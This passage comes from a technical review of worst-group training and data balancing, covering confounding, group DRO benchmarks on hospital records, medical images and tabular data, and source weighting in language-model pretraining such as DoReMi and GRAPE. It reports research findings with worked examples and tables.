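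| Digits with entangled colour | Joint | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well on the plain digits, where the label determines the shape and the colour is related to the shape only through the label. After balancing, the colour no longer predicts the label, so using it doesn't help the network, while the shape is as informative as before. Schrouff and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the colour from the network's internal representation. Its accuracy was 99.6% without balancing and 48.6% with it, which is no better than guessing.

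They proved that joint balancing leads to the best model for any strength of the link if the original data meet two conditions. First, among examples with the same label, the genuine features must not depend on the attribute. Second, among examples with the same attribute, the other features must have no link to the label or to the genuine features. The plain digits meet both conditions. The network must also be able to separate the genuine features from the rest, which balancing can't guarantee.

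The digits with a second confounder violate the condition on the other features, because these images also contain a green cross on the left or right whose position is correlated with both the label and the colour. Jointly balancing label and colour removes only the link between those two variables. Much of the link between the cross and the label remained, so the network relied on the cross, and its accuracy fell by 12 points when the cross stopped being informative.

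"Entangled" means one feature depends on both the label and the attribute, as the colour of a bear's fur may depend on its species and its surroundings. In this version of the digits, the noise was red only if the digit was low and a hidden attribute had the value 0. Balancing made the label independent of the hidden attribute, but red noise still appeared only with low digits, so a network could learn that red means low. In the test images, the colour depended on the attribute alone, and half of the high digits had red noise. A network that relies on colour misclassifies all of those red high digits, which would explain the worst-group accuracy of zero.

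### Balancing is not the same as deleting an arrow

In the review task, the features cause the label instead of the other way round. The model had to predict from the text of an Amazon review whether readers had found it helpful. Schrouff and colleagues added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the" and "my", and used a hidden variable to link the suffix to the label. Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9%. Overall accuracy fell from 65.8% to 57.4%, partly because the model lost a shortcut that worked on the training data. The researchers describe this fall as a serious drawback, but on data without the link, the jointly balanced model was slightly more accurate than the model trained without joint balancing.

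However, a small example shows a real drawback. Suppose there are 400 reviews, with 100 for each combination of writing quality (good or poor) and suffix, so that quality and suffix are unrelated. For simplicity, the suffix stands in for the hidden variable that also affects the label.

| Writing | Suffix | Found helpful | Total weight after balancing | Found helpful after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
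| Good | X | 90% | 84 | 83% |
| Good | Y | 60% | 116 | 74% |
| Poor | X | 40% | 116 | 26% |
| Poor | Y | 10% | 84 | 17% |

After balancing, readers found exactly half of the reviews with each suffix helpful, as intended. But among reviews of the same writing quality, the suffix still predicts the label, so using it can still improve a model's predictions. Balancing also created a new link between suffix and writing quality. Good writing now makes up 42% of the reviews with suffix X and 58% of those with suffix Y.

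This happens because writing quality and the hidden variable both affect the label. If readers found a poorly written review helpful, the hidden variable probably worked in its favour. Quality and suffix are therefore related among reviews with the same label, even though they are unrelated overall. Balancing weights reviews by label and suffix, which spreads this relationship to the whole dataset. Deleting the arrow from the hidden variable to the label instead would make the suffix uninformative to the model and keep good writing equally common with both suffixes.

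The difference matters if developers then add a regulariser that penalises the model when its predictions are distributed differently for the two suffixes. A model that uses only the writing avoids this penalty on the original reviews. On the balanced reviews, it predicts "helpful" more often for suffix Y, so the penalty discourages it from using the writing.

Schrouff and colleagues saw this in their experiments. On the original reviews, a strong enough penalty kept accuracy almost constant as they varied the link between suffix and label. On the balanced reviews, a moderate penalty made accuracy less stable, and accuracy was lower overall for similar penalties. This is better evidence of harm from balancing than the fall from 65.8% to 57.4%, because both models were evaluated on the same tests.

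The penalty used for the digits compares predictions only among images with the same label. It made little difference on the plain digits and markedly improved worst-group accuracy when the colour was entangled. With a second confounder, it reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, probably because the network then relied entirely on the green cross.

### The group with the higher error may be the wrong one to balance

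A developer who sees that a model does worse for women than for men might balance the data by sex. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, tested what happens when the gap has another cause. One of their four tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, where a pacemaker was a misleading clue. Pacemaker presence matched the diagnosis for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. They applied resampling and group DRO with many definitions of the groups, and measured accuracy on data where pacemakers did not help predict the diagnosis. The other three tasks had the same structure, and the table gives their summary of the results, with the X-ray variables as labels.

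| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse-off sex | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Sex and diagnosis | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Pacemaker and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Pacemaker, diagnosis and sex | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Weighting by sex can't remove the shortcut, because the pacemaker agrees with the diagnosis at least 80% of the time within each sex. Weighting by pacemaker and diagnosis can reduce the agreement to 50%, but 80% of the patients for whom the two disagree still belong to one sex. That imbalance may be why adding sex to the groups helped a little more.

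Grouping by sex didn't help, since the differences from ERM were small compared with the variation between runs. Splitting the useful groups more finely did no harm, and mislabelling up to about 10% of the group memberships made little difference. Random groups generally made results worse than ERM. Alloula and colleagues therefore advise against using these methods when nobody knows whether the recorded attributes are related to the problem. They studied only spurious correlations, and they knew the cause because they had built it into the data.

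### Why the best possible model can have unequal errors

Confounding can also mislead people who compare error rates between groups. Suppose the best prediction from a medical test is wrong 5% of the time when the result is clear and 40% of the time when it is unclear. These figures are the same for everyone, but 80% of group A and only 40% of group B get clear results. The best model then has an error rate of 12% for A and 26% for B, even though it treats people with the same result identically. No other model that sees only the test result could do better for either group.

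Pfohl and colleagues propose adding a controlled comparison, which weights the whole population so that some variable, such as the test result, has the same distribution as in one group, and then compares the population's error rate with that group's. If A and B are equally large, the population's error rate is 19%. Weighting it to have 40% clear results raises this to 26%, the same as for B. The mix of test results therefore explains the whole difference.

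Which variable to control for depends on the causal graph. If groups differ only in their inputs, as here, controlling for the inputs removes the gap. If a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, controlling for the label removes the gap, provided the model doesn't use group membership. If the same inputs imply different risks in different groups, neither method is enough in general, but controlling for the predicted risk still works if the model predicts each group's risk as well as possible.

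Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census data. Differences in the inputs explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups in predicting income than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance. In the insurance task, giving the model a person's group improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people from different groups with the same recorded inputs had different chances of being enrolled.

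Controlling for the test result can make a poor model look acceptable. Suppose the model were wrong after 60% of unclear results instead of 40%. Its error rate would be 16% for A and 38% for B. The gap would again be zero after controlling for the test result, although a better model could cut B's error to 26%. The model may handle unclear results badly because its training data contained too few people from B, but the comparison would still attribute the whole gap to the mix of results. It also can't show whether it is acceptable that B gets fewer clear results.

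Controlling for the inputs tells us little if they almost reveal group membership, because hardly any similar people from different groups can then be compared. This is a practical problem with medical images. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* reports tests in which classifiers could identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with an AUC of at least 0.98.

Networks trained to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays perform differently for men and women, even when trained on equal numbers of each. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) found that gaps for the same disease differed between two datasets, which is hard to explain by anatomy alone, although breast tissue had seemed a plausible cause.

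Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, studied chest drains instead, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The network was more confident that a patient had a collapsed lung when a drain was visible. In one dataset, about half of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, regardless of sex. Among patients without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of the men and 14.7% of the women had a drain, so relying on drains would cause more false alarms for men. When Olesen and colleagues made drains equally common for both sexes in the test set, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

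They concluded that drains explain most of the gap, though other illnesses may also contribute and non-experts provided some of the drain labels. But equalising the drains changed only the test set. The network still relies on drains, which are a sign of treatment, so it may miss the condition in patients of either sex who haven't been treated yet.

### Similar gaps can need different remedies

In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) describe three ways groups can differ in medical imaging data: how common a disease is (prevalence), how it looks (presentation) and how people label it (annotation). For each, they give one example where a model should use the difference and one where it shouldn't.

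| Difference | The model should use it | The model shouldn't use it | Remedy in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics affects who appears in the data | More data, balancing, or removing information about the group |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women | Some regions send patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease | Better data |
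| Annotation | Doctors consider age when diagnosing osteoporosis | Software extracts labels less accurately from reports in one language | Consistent new labels |

The two examples in each row have the same causal structure apart from the judgement about fairness, and Jones and colleagues stress that observational data alone can't distinguish them. Their rule of thumb is to imagine using the model in an unbiased setting and ask whether the difference would remain. If so, ordinary training is usually appropriate, and including each patient's group as an input may even help.

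Balancing by age would do harm in the Alzheimer's example. Suppose that 30% of older patients and 5% of younger ones have the disease, and the two groups are equally large. A finding on a brain scan is three times as common in patients with the disease as in those without. Among patients with this finding, the true risk is 56% for older patients and 14% for younger ones. Joint balancing sets the rate of disease to 17.5% in both groups, so a model trained on the balanced data would estimate a 39% risk for everyone with the finding, which is too low for older patients and too high for younger ones.

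Removing information about the group has a similar drawback. The *Primer* proves that if ordinary training would use that information, removing it lowers performance on data like the training data. Such methods can be useful only if the link is expected to change or disappear.

Balancing doesn't address the problem in the other two unfair examples, since reweighting can't reveal what a disease looked like at an earlier stage or correct wrong labels. If the test labels are wrong in the same way, the measured gap is also unreliable.

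### How much can developers find out about the causes?

Before choosing weights, developers need to know which attribute the model is misusing, whether the label causes the features or the other way round, and what else is correlated with the label. They also have to decide whether the attribute will still be correlated with the label where people use the model. They can answer only some of these questions from data.

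Some algorithms try to infer a causal graph from data, but several graphs often fit equally well. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, applied one of these algorithms to the Adult census data, and it couldn't determine the direction of two arrows, including the one between gender and occupation. They generated artificial data from two of the possible graphs and trained models without some of the inputs. With one graph, the effect of leaving out inputs ranged from a 13-point decrease in the gap in true-positive rates to a 15-point increase. With the other, leaving out inputs always reduced the gap. Knowledge of the subject can settle the direction of some arrows, but the census data alone weren't enough to determine which result to expect.

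Schrouff and colleagues balanced hair colour and gender in CelebA, which raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4% but left it well below the average of 83.9%. Starting from a pretrained network raised both accuracies but hardly changed the difference in error rates between genders, so poor features didn't seem to be the main problem. Training on the original data with a penalty for depending on gender gave a worst-group accuracy of only 14.6%. They suspected another confounder because this resembled the result for the digits with a green cross, but they found no obvious candidate among the other recorded attributes, so the diagnosis is tentative.

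Looking at the errors can also suggest an attribute that nobody recorded. Olesen and colleagues sorted X-rays into clusters and inspected those on which a network did best and worst at detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. They noticed heart-monitor cables and labelled only 400 images, 100 from each of four clusters. Among patients without the condition, cables appeared in 95% of the images from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with it, the figures were 50% and 99%. This suggests that the network treats cables as a sign of the condition. The method is less useful for clues that people can't see.

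When developers have identified and recorded the confounder, simple balancing can work well. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied texts from two sources, such as clinical notes from different places, in which positive cases were about four times as common in one source as in the other. They tested the models on data with this pattern reversed. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over three datasets, was 57% for both ERM and group DRO, and 65% when they discarded examples to make the label independent of the source.

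They recommend drawing a causal graph before collecting data, while developers can still record likely confounders or avoid creating them. Their experiments covered only confounders with two values. If a confounder has hundreds of categories, such as rare illnesses, the rarest ones limit how much balanced data is left. Continuous variables such as pollution are even harder to balance. Developers can't balance a confounder at all if they have no record of it and no substitute for it.

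## What do large comparisons of these methods find?

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced a method and tested it on a few datasets. Larger comparisons run many methods on the same data with similar tuning, and their results are less favourable. Training for the worst group often gives large gains on images with a known shortcut, such as those in Waterbirds and CelebA, but it seldom improves predictions from patient and household records.

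### Hospital records

*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used three databases of hospital records for five prediction tasks. The largest database, from Stanford, covered 212,140 patients. For these patients, the models predicted at admission whether the patient would die in hospital, stay for at least seven days or return within 30 days of discharge. The other two databases covered 21,139 and 30,680 intensive care patients, and the models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. The study grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time.

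They compared ERM on all patients with several alternatives: training a separate model for each group, drawing equal numbers from each group in every training step, choosing settings by the worst group's results, and five versions of group DRO. They measured AUC, loss and calibration error (the average gap between the predicted risks and the estimated true risks).

The alternatives rarely beat ERM for any group. In predicting deaths in the Stanford data, ERM had an AUC of 0.83. Group DRO improved only the calibration error for patients aged 75 or older, which fell from 0.0068 to 0.0031. With 13 groups and three measures, each method had 39 chances to look better than ERM, so one improvement could easily be luck. Drawing equal numbers from each group roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients but did not improve their AUC. In the intensive-care tasks, ERM did best overall and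 for every group.

When the groups were based on age, group DRO made the predictions worse, especially for younger patients. One reason may be that the groups' losses mostly reflected how often patients died. In the Stanford data, 0.7% of patients under 30 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 or older. A model that predicted each group's average risk for all its patients would have a logistic loss of 0.04 for the youngest group and 0.17 for the oldest. The ERM model's AUC was 0.73 for both groups, so it ranked patients equally well in each. One version of group DRO subtracts this baseline loss, much like a calibration constant in Słowik and Bottou's formulation. It was the least harmful of the five versions, but no better than ERM.

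Słowik and Bottou recommend training separate models like these to check how much a group could gain. The separate models rarely did better than the shared one, which suggests that the groups were not losing performance by sharing a model. The check is imperfect because each separate model has less data to learn from. The worst-off group was not always a minority. White patients made up more than half of the Stanford data but had the lowest AUC of any racial or ethnic group, 0.80 compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for the others.

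The study could have missed some improvements. Only about 170 of the patients under 30 died, and about 43 of those deaths would have been in the test set. The 95% confidence interval for that group's AUC ran from 0.64 to 0.80. Pfohl and colleagues used flexible models and large datasets, and they note that smaller models or more extreme imbalances might give different results. They didn't examine groups defined by a combination of attributes, such as older Black women.

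### Census data and other tables

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, compared 17 types of model on eight datasets, using more than 340,000 configurations. The tasks included predicting income and public health insurance from US census data, diabetes from a health survey, and reoffending from the COMPAS dataset. They split each dataset into four groups using two binary attributes, usually race and sex.

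Tree ensembles such as XGBoost, trained only to be accurate on average, matched or beat the DRO and fairness methods on every dataset. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost had significantly higher overall and worst-group accuracy than both group DRO and chi-squared DRO. In two cases, another method had higher worst-group accuracy than any tree ensemble, but neither difference was statistically significant.

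XGBoost also took far less computing time to tune. On the largest dataset, with 499,350 people, a search over about 12,000 XGBoost configurations took one day on a single processor, or about seven seconds per configuration. A search over 3,250 configurations of chi-squared DRO took 58 days of computing on a graphics processor, or about 26 minutes per configuration.

These results are a good reason to try a tree ensemble first on tabular data, but they are weaker evidence about the worst-case objective. The DRO methods needed a loss that changes smoothly with the parameters, so Gardner and colleagues used them only with neural networks, which tend to do worse than tree ensembles on tables. The difference in performance could come from the model type, the objective or both. Gardner and colleagues say they have not shown that robust methods can't match XGBoost.

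### Images and text, with group labels

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method, then ran the best one three times. They also sorted the differences between training and test data into four types: spurious correlation, attribute imbalance (some attributes are rare), class imbalance (some labels are rare) and attribute generalisation (some attributes are missing from the training data).

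The table shows worst-group accuracy when group labels were available for both training and choosing settings. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs, and CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR contain chest X-rays. In NICO++ and ImageNetBG, the test photographs include contexts or backgrounds that the training data lack. (Three other datasets are left out because the paper's summary and detailed tables give different figures for them.)

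| Dataset | Differences between training and test data | ERM | Group DRO | Gain for worst group | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 69.1% | 78.6% | +9.5 | +4.7 |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 62.6% | 89.0% | +26.4 | −3.7 |
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 82.6% | 85.6% | +3.0 | −0.3 |
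| CheXpert | Attribute and class imbalance | 50.2% | 74.5% | +24.3 | −8.0 |
| CivilComments | Attribute and class imbalance | 63.7% | 70.6% | +6.9 | −3.6 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.8% | 76.0% | +9.2 | +0.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.9% | 74.4% | +5.5 | −1.3 |
| NICO++ | Attribute and class imbalance, missing attributes | 37.6% | 37.8% | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| ImageNetBG | Missing attributes | 81.0% | 78.2% | −2.8 | −1.1 |

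Group DRO helped in seven of the nine cases, including both sets of X-rays. It did not help when the test data contained attributes missing from the training data, which is expected because the method can only reweight existing examples. Yang and colleagues chose the settings for this comparison by accuracy on the test set, so the figures are roughly the best each method could do.

The gain on CheXpert could come from a changed decision threshold rather than better ranking of patients, because each group there combines an attribute with a label. Suppose that 10% of patients are ill. With one threshold, a model flags 50% of the ill patients and clears 95% of the healthy ones. With a lower threshold, it flags 80% of the ill and clears 80% of the healthy. Worst-group accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, although the model ranks the patients as before and so its AUC is unchanged. Overall accuracy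 falls from 90.5% to 80%, and the share of flagged patients who are ill falls from 53% to 31%.

The results on CheXpert are similar. With group DRO, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to 78.9%. Precision, the share of predictions of a class that are correct, fell from 37.6% to 28.3% for the class where it was lower. Overall AUC rose only from 0.848 to 0.860. Yang and colleagues also found this conflict between worst-group accuracy and precision on other datasets. Finding more cases may well be worth extra false alarms, but developers can often do that by changing the decision threshold of an ordinary model.

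Group labels were not necessary for the gain on CheXpert. When Yang and colleagues withheld them and used the two classes as the groups, group DRO still reached 74.7%. The labels mattered much more on MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, where group DRO without them scored 64.1% and 67.4%, slightly below ERM. The main problem in both datasets is a rare attribute, which balancing the classes does not address.

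### Medical images and recent comparisons

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, trained more than 7,000 models to compare 11 methods on ten sets of medical images, ranging from eye photographs to brain scans. They defined groups by age, sex, race or skin type, without combining these with the diagnosis, and used AUC as their main measure. None of the methods, including group DRO and equal sampling of the groups, was significantly better than ERM, either on data from the original source or on data from another hospital or scanner.

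How developers chose between trained models made more difference. Zong and colleagues found that selection rules that consider the worst-off group can improve that group's results, so a comparison is misleading if it uses different rules for different methods. However, five of the ten datasets had fewer than 600 images or scans, and one had only 110. With so few patients, a useful improvement might not be statistically significant.

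Delzer and Bender found that group DRO and last-layer retraining generally did worse than explanation-based methods in tests with scarce data and an extremely strong shortcut. They ran the methods that need group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from a tool that clusters explanations of the model's decisions. The tool worked poorly when the shortcut was complex or the groups were very unequal. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO to a model that had already learned the shortcut, rather than from the start of training, which may have put group DRO at a disadvantage.

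Tan and colleagues compared 19 methods on clinical notes and other texts while changing the link between a text's source and its label. Ordinary training performed poorly when the link changed, and removing the link from the training data remained a strong baseline. Gourabathina and colleagues compared their low-dimensional correction with 24 other methods. They also studied cases where developers know only some of the relevant groups. They proved that there is always at least one group whose omission has one of two effects: either group DRO has no advantage over ERM on the remaining groups, or some group DRO solution is worse than ERM for the omitted group. In the original θ example, listing only group A gives θ = 0, and B's loss rises from 0.81 under ERM to 1.

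The table summarises the comparisons that measured gains over ordinary training. Gains are in percentage points of worst-group accuracy unless the table says otherwise.

| Comparison | Test bed | Group labels used | Gain over ordinary training | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfohl and colleagues | Hospital records, 5 tasks | Training and choosing settings | No consistent gain in AUC, loss or calibration | 95% intervals, wide for small groups |
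| Gardner and colleagues | 8 tabular datasets | Group DRO only, among the DRO methods discussed here | No significant gain over tree ensembles; significantly worse on 3 large datasets | 95% intervals; objective and type of model both differ |
| Yang and colleagues, group DRO | 9 image and text datasets | Training and choosing settings | −2.8 to +26.4 | 3 runs; settings chosen on test data |
| Yang and colleagues, CVaR | The same 9 datasets | None | −18.2 to +8.5 | 3 runs |
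| Yang and colleagues, Just Train Twice | The same 9 datasets | None | −12.2 to +18.7 | 3 runs |
| Zong and colleagues | 10 sets of medical images | Training | No significant gain | Significance tests; several tiny datasets |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | 2 sets of patients' records | None | Their own method: +0.9 and +6.1 | 3 runs |

### What did methods without group labels achieve?

The next table shows Yang and colleagues' results when they used no group labels at all. They chose settings by accuracy on the worst class. The last column shows results for a simple method that samples the classes equally and ignores the groups.

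| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | Just Train Twice | Learning from Failure | Equal class sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 75.5% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 60.2% | 48.3% | 53.0% | 74.1% |
| MetaShift | 82.1% | 83.5% | 82.6% | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 50.2% | 60.4% | 13.7% | 74.3% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 62.9% | 51.0% | 42.2% | 61.0% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 48.2% | 65.1% | 57.3% | 66.8% |
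| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6% | 68.0% | 64.9% | 62.2% | 67.5% |
| NICO++ | 35.0% | 27.8% | 30.6% | 28.8% | 30.6% |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8% | 74.8% | 77.0% | 70.1% | 77.7% |
| Average | 62.3% | 61.2% | 61.2% | 52.7% | 67.0% |

On average, CVaR and Just Train Twice were slightly worse than ERM, and Learning from Failure was much worse. All three beat ERM on Waterbirds, but only CVaR also beat it on CelebA. Equal class sampling had the best average, almost entirely because of its results on CelebA and CheXpert, where one class is much rarer than the other.

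The error-based methods may have done poorly partly because their settings were chosen without group labels, although the selection rule, worst-class accuracy, was fairly good. Compared with the best possible choice, it lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.0 points on CelebA and 0.4 on CheXpert, while choosing by overall accuracy lowered it by 18.6 and 30.9 points. Even when Yang and colleagues used validation group labels, Just Train Twice reached only 66.0% on CelebA, with a standard deviation of about 12 points between runs. Liu and colleagues had reported 81.1%.

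In Gardner and colleagues' experiments, chi-squared DRO was among the methods that did worse than XGBoost on the large datasets. CVaR with DORO discards the examples with the highest losses and trains on the rest. In one of the two exceptions, it had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method on the Adult income data, but not by a significant margin.

Gardner and colleagues also found that a model with a good worst-case loss can have poor worst-group accuracy. When they chose chi-squared DRO models by CVaR instead of accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell significantly on several datasets. XGBoost models scored about equally well under both rules. Overall accuracy was the safer guide because it correlated strongly with worst-group accuracy (median coefficient 0.87 across datasets and methods). This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' results on CelebA and CheXpert, probably because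 Gardner and colleagues defined groups by attributes alone, so no group consisted entirely of one rare class.

Newer methods have done better on some real records. Gourabathina and colleagues' correction did better on intensive-care data, and Barrainkua and colleagues' SPECTRE did better on US census data. The methods' designers reported both results, and neither method simply gives more weight to high losses.

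### Why are the gains on Waterbirds and CelebA so much larger?

A method can improve accuracy only as far as the data allow. On Waterbirds, the type of bird is usually visible, and the ERM model gets the rare combinations wrong because it relies on the background. When Yang and colleagues kept the earlier layers of an ERM model and retrained only the last one on balanced data, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% to 91.0%, so at least 21.9 points of the error were avoidable with features the network already had.

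Nobody can predict most hospital deaths with similar certainty at admission. Much of the error comes from events that haven't happened yet or facts nobody recorded, so reweighting the data can't remove it. The Stanford models also received age, sex and race as inputs, so a flexible network could already treat the groups differently where that helped. In terms of the original θ example, the problem was closer to noise than to a conflict between groups.

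Gourabathina and colleagues' results suggest that the gain is limited by how far ERM's worst-group accuracy falls below its average. On the registry of heart patients, that gap was only 1.8 points, and their method gained 0.9 points. On the intensive-care data, the gap was 7.9 points and the gain was 6.1.

Results also depend on how the groups are defined. Researchers built Waterbirds around a known shortcut and used it to define the groups. Hospital studies usually define groups by sex, age or race, which may have little to do with what the model gets wrong. Alloula and colleagues' pacemaker experiment showed that balancing by the shortcut can work on the same images where balancing by sex fails. A study that finds no gain with demographic groups therefore doesn't rule out a gain with better-chosen ones.

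The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. In Waterbirds and CelebA, each group contains only one class, so a model can improve its worst-group accuracy by predicting the rare class more often. Pfohl et al. and Zong et al. relied largely on AUC, which doesn't change when a model merely raises all its predictions. Yang et al. and Zong et al. both included CheXpert, where Yang et al. found a gain of 24 points, but Zong et al. found no significant gain across datasets.

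### Weak baselines and unequal tuning

The apparent benefit of group DRO also depends on how well ERM does. On CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 41% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, 47% in Liu and colleagues', 63% in Yang and colleagues' and 80% in Idrissi and colleagues'. Group DRO reached 87% to 89% in all four, so its gain ranged from 7 to 47 points, almost entirely because the ERM baselines differed.

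Pretraining can change the baseline just as much. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same type of image network on Waterbirds with ERM, its worst-group accuracy was 51.2% after pretraining on 1.2 million images and 82.7% after pretraining on 3.6 billion images from Instagram. On CheXpert, the same change raised worst-group accuracy only from 40.4% to 48.7%. The larger collection may have helped less there because chest X-rays have less in common with Instagram pictures than bird photographs do.

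Unequal tuning can also favour ERM. Pfohl and colleagues chose the network's size, learning rate and dropout for ERM and reused those values for group DRO, tuning only group DRO's other settings and stopping rule. Sagawa and colleagues had found that a strong L2 penalty greatly improves group DRO, but Yang and colleagues later tuned the learning rate and batch size of image networks without varying the penalty. This may be one reason why they got only 78.6% with group DRO on Waterbirds, when Liu and colleagues had obtained 91.4%.

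### The case for group DRO

A defender of group DRO can point to MIMIC-CXR, a dataset of X-rays from real patients, where worst-group accuracy rose from 68.9% to 74.4%, with a standard deviation between runs of only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Average accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Overall AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.837, so the model ranked patients slightly less well, but someone who prioritizes the worst-off group would accept that loss. The defender can also point to a gain of 6.9 points on CivilComments, which consists of real comments that mention religion, gender and other identities, since filtering such comments is a practical task.

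These gains support using group labels, but not always the worst-case objective. In Yang and colleagues' comparison with group labels, weighting groups inversely to their size averaged 74.9% worst-group accuracy across the nine datasets, compared with 73.9% for group DRO and 64.7% for ERM. On CivilComments, this weighting reached 72.5% and group DRO 70.6%.

Group DRO clearly beat the simple weights on two datasets, MultiNLI (76.0% against 68.8%) and MIMIC-CXR (74.4% against 71.6%). These are also the only two datasets where Yang and colleagues identified attribute imbalance as the sole difference between training and test data. Idrissi and colleagues had found the same advantage on MultiNLI. Group DRO adjusts the groups' weights according to their losses, so it can help when a group's size is a poor guide to how much weight it needs. Two datasets are too few to establish a rule, but they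 suggest that Group DRO is most likely to be worth the extra effort when attribute imbalance is the only difference.

The null results don't rule out other exceptions. Gardner and colleagues used only four broad groups in each dataset, which could hide gains for smaller groups, and the confidence intervals in the hospital study were wide for the groups with the fewest deaths. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that routinely testing these methods may be worthwhile because some of them helped particular groups, but they found no way to predict when that would happen. For a group that ordinary training serves badly, they consider it more promising to collect more of its data or to record additional information that makes its outcomes easier to predict.

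## Does worst-group training help large language models?

Most of the evidence so far concerns models that choose among a few labels. Developers of large language models, which generate text, have used the same worst-case objective at three stages of training, and "group" means something different at each stage.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and a group is a source of text, such as Wikipedia or computer code. In preference training, the model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and a group is a population of raters. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and a group can be a set of problems of similar difficulty. Only preference training has groups made up of people, so it is the only stage where worst-group results bear directly on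 fairness.

### Weighting sources of text

Developers have to decide how much of each source to include in pretraining. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to make this choice in three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on a default mix of sources.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, using each source's excess loss, which is the second model's loss minus the reference model's.
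3. Average the source weights over the second training run, then train a large model in the ordinary way on text mixed in those proportions.

DoReMi thus keeps the weights and discards the robust model. It subtracts the reference model's loss from the second model's loss to adjust for how hard each kind of text is to predict. Suppose the second model has a loss of 5.1 on random strings and 2.5 on encyclopaedia articles, and the reference model has losses of 5.0 and 2.0. Plain group DRO would put its weight on the random strings, even though they are unpredictable. The excess losses are 0.1 and 0.5, so DoReMi favours the articles. But the reference loss is only what ordinary training achieved, which may be higher than the best achievable loss. If the reference model did badly on a language because the default mix contained little of it, DoReMi treats part of that avoidable loss as if the language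 were inherently hard to predict.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on The Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. They used two models with 280 million parameters to set the weights for one with 8 billion, which added 8% to the compute needed to train the large model. One collection of web pages rose from 11% to 61% of the mix, while scientific papers from ArXiv fell from 11% to 0.4%. Average accuracy on five language tasks rose by 6.5 points, and the model reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Its loss was lower than the baseline's on every source, even those DoReMi had given less weight. One possible reason is that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, while the text in between also helps with other sources. The weights weren't stable, though, as small models with a billion parameters gave more weight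 to a different web collection.

DoReMi is still a standard point of comparison, for example in *GEM* (2026), but later tests were less favourable. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources. No existing method consistently beat an equal mix, and some results were up to 6.9 points worse in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. This is partly because DoReMi implicitly assumes that text from one source lowers the loss only on that source. The *Aioli* method estimates during training how text from each source affects the loss on the others. It beat the equal mix on all six combinations, but only by 0.27 points on average. These are average perplexities, so they show how well DoReMi mixes data overall, not whether it protects a neglected source.

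The starting mix can also matter a great deal. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) compares two versions of DoReMi, "proportional" and "uniform", names that presumably refer to the reference mix. At the largest compute budget, the loss on a translation test was 2.54 for the proportional version, 6.02 for the uniform one, and 2.55 for the sampling scheme of OLMo, an open language model. OLMo's scheme beat both versions of DoReMi on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

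*GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) drops the reference model and applies group DRO to the target tasks, meaning those the model should end up doing well. A task gets more weight if its loss is falling slowly relative to its current value. For example, a task whose loss falls from 4.0 to 3.9 (2.5%) gets more weight than one whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9 (5%). The method then adds text from the sources that most help the tasks with more weight. In one experiment, the sources were widely used languages and the targets were eight languages with little available text. Models trained with GRAPE predicted text in the target languages better than the baselines.

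Of these pretraining results, GRAPE's is the closest to a finding about fairness, because speakers of the eight languages might get a more useful model. However, a model that predicts text better may not answer people's questions better. Slow improvement is also an ambiguous signal, because a task also stops improving when its loss is already as low as it can go.

### When groups of people want different answers

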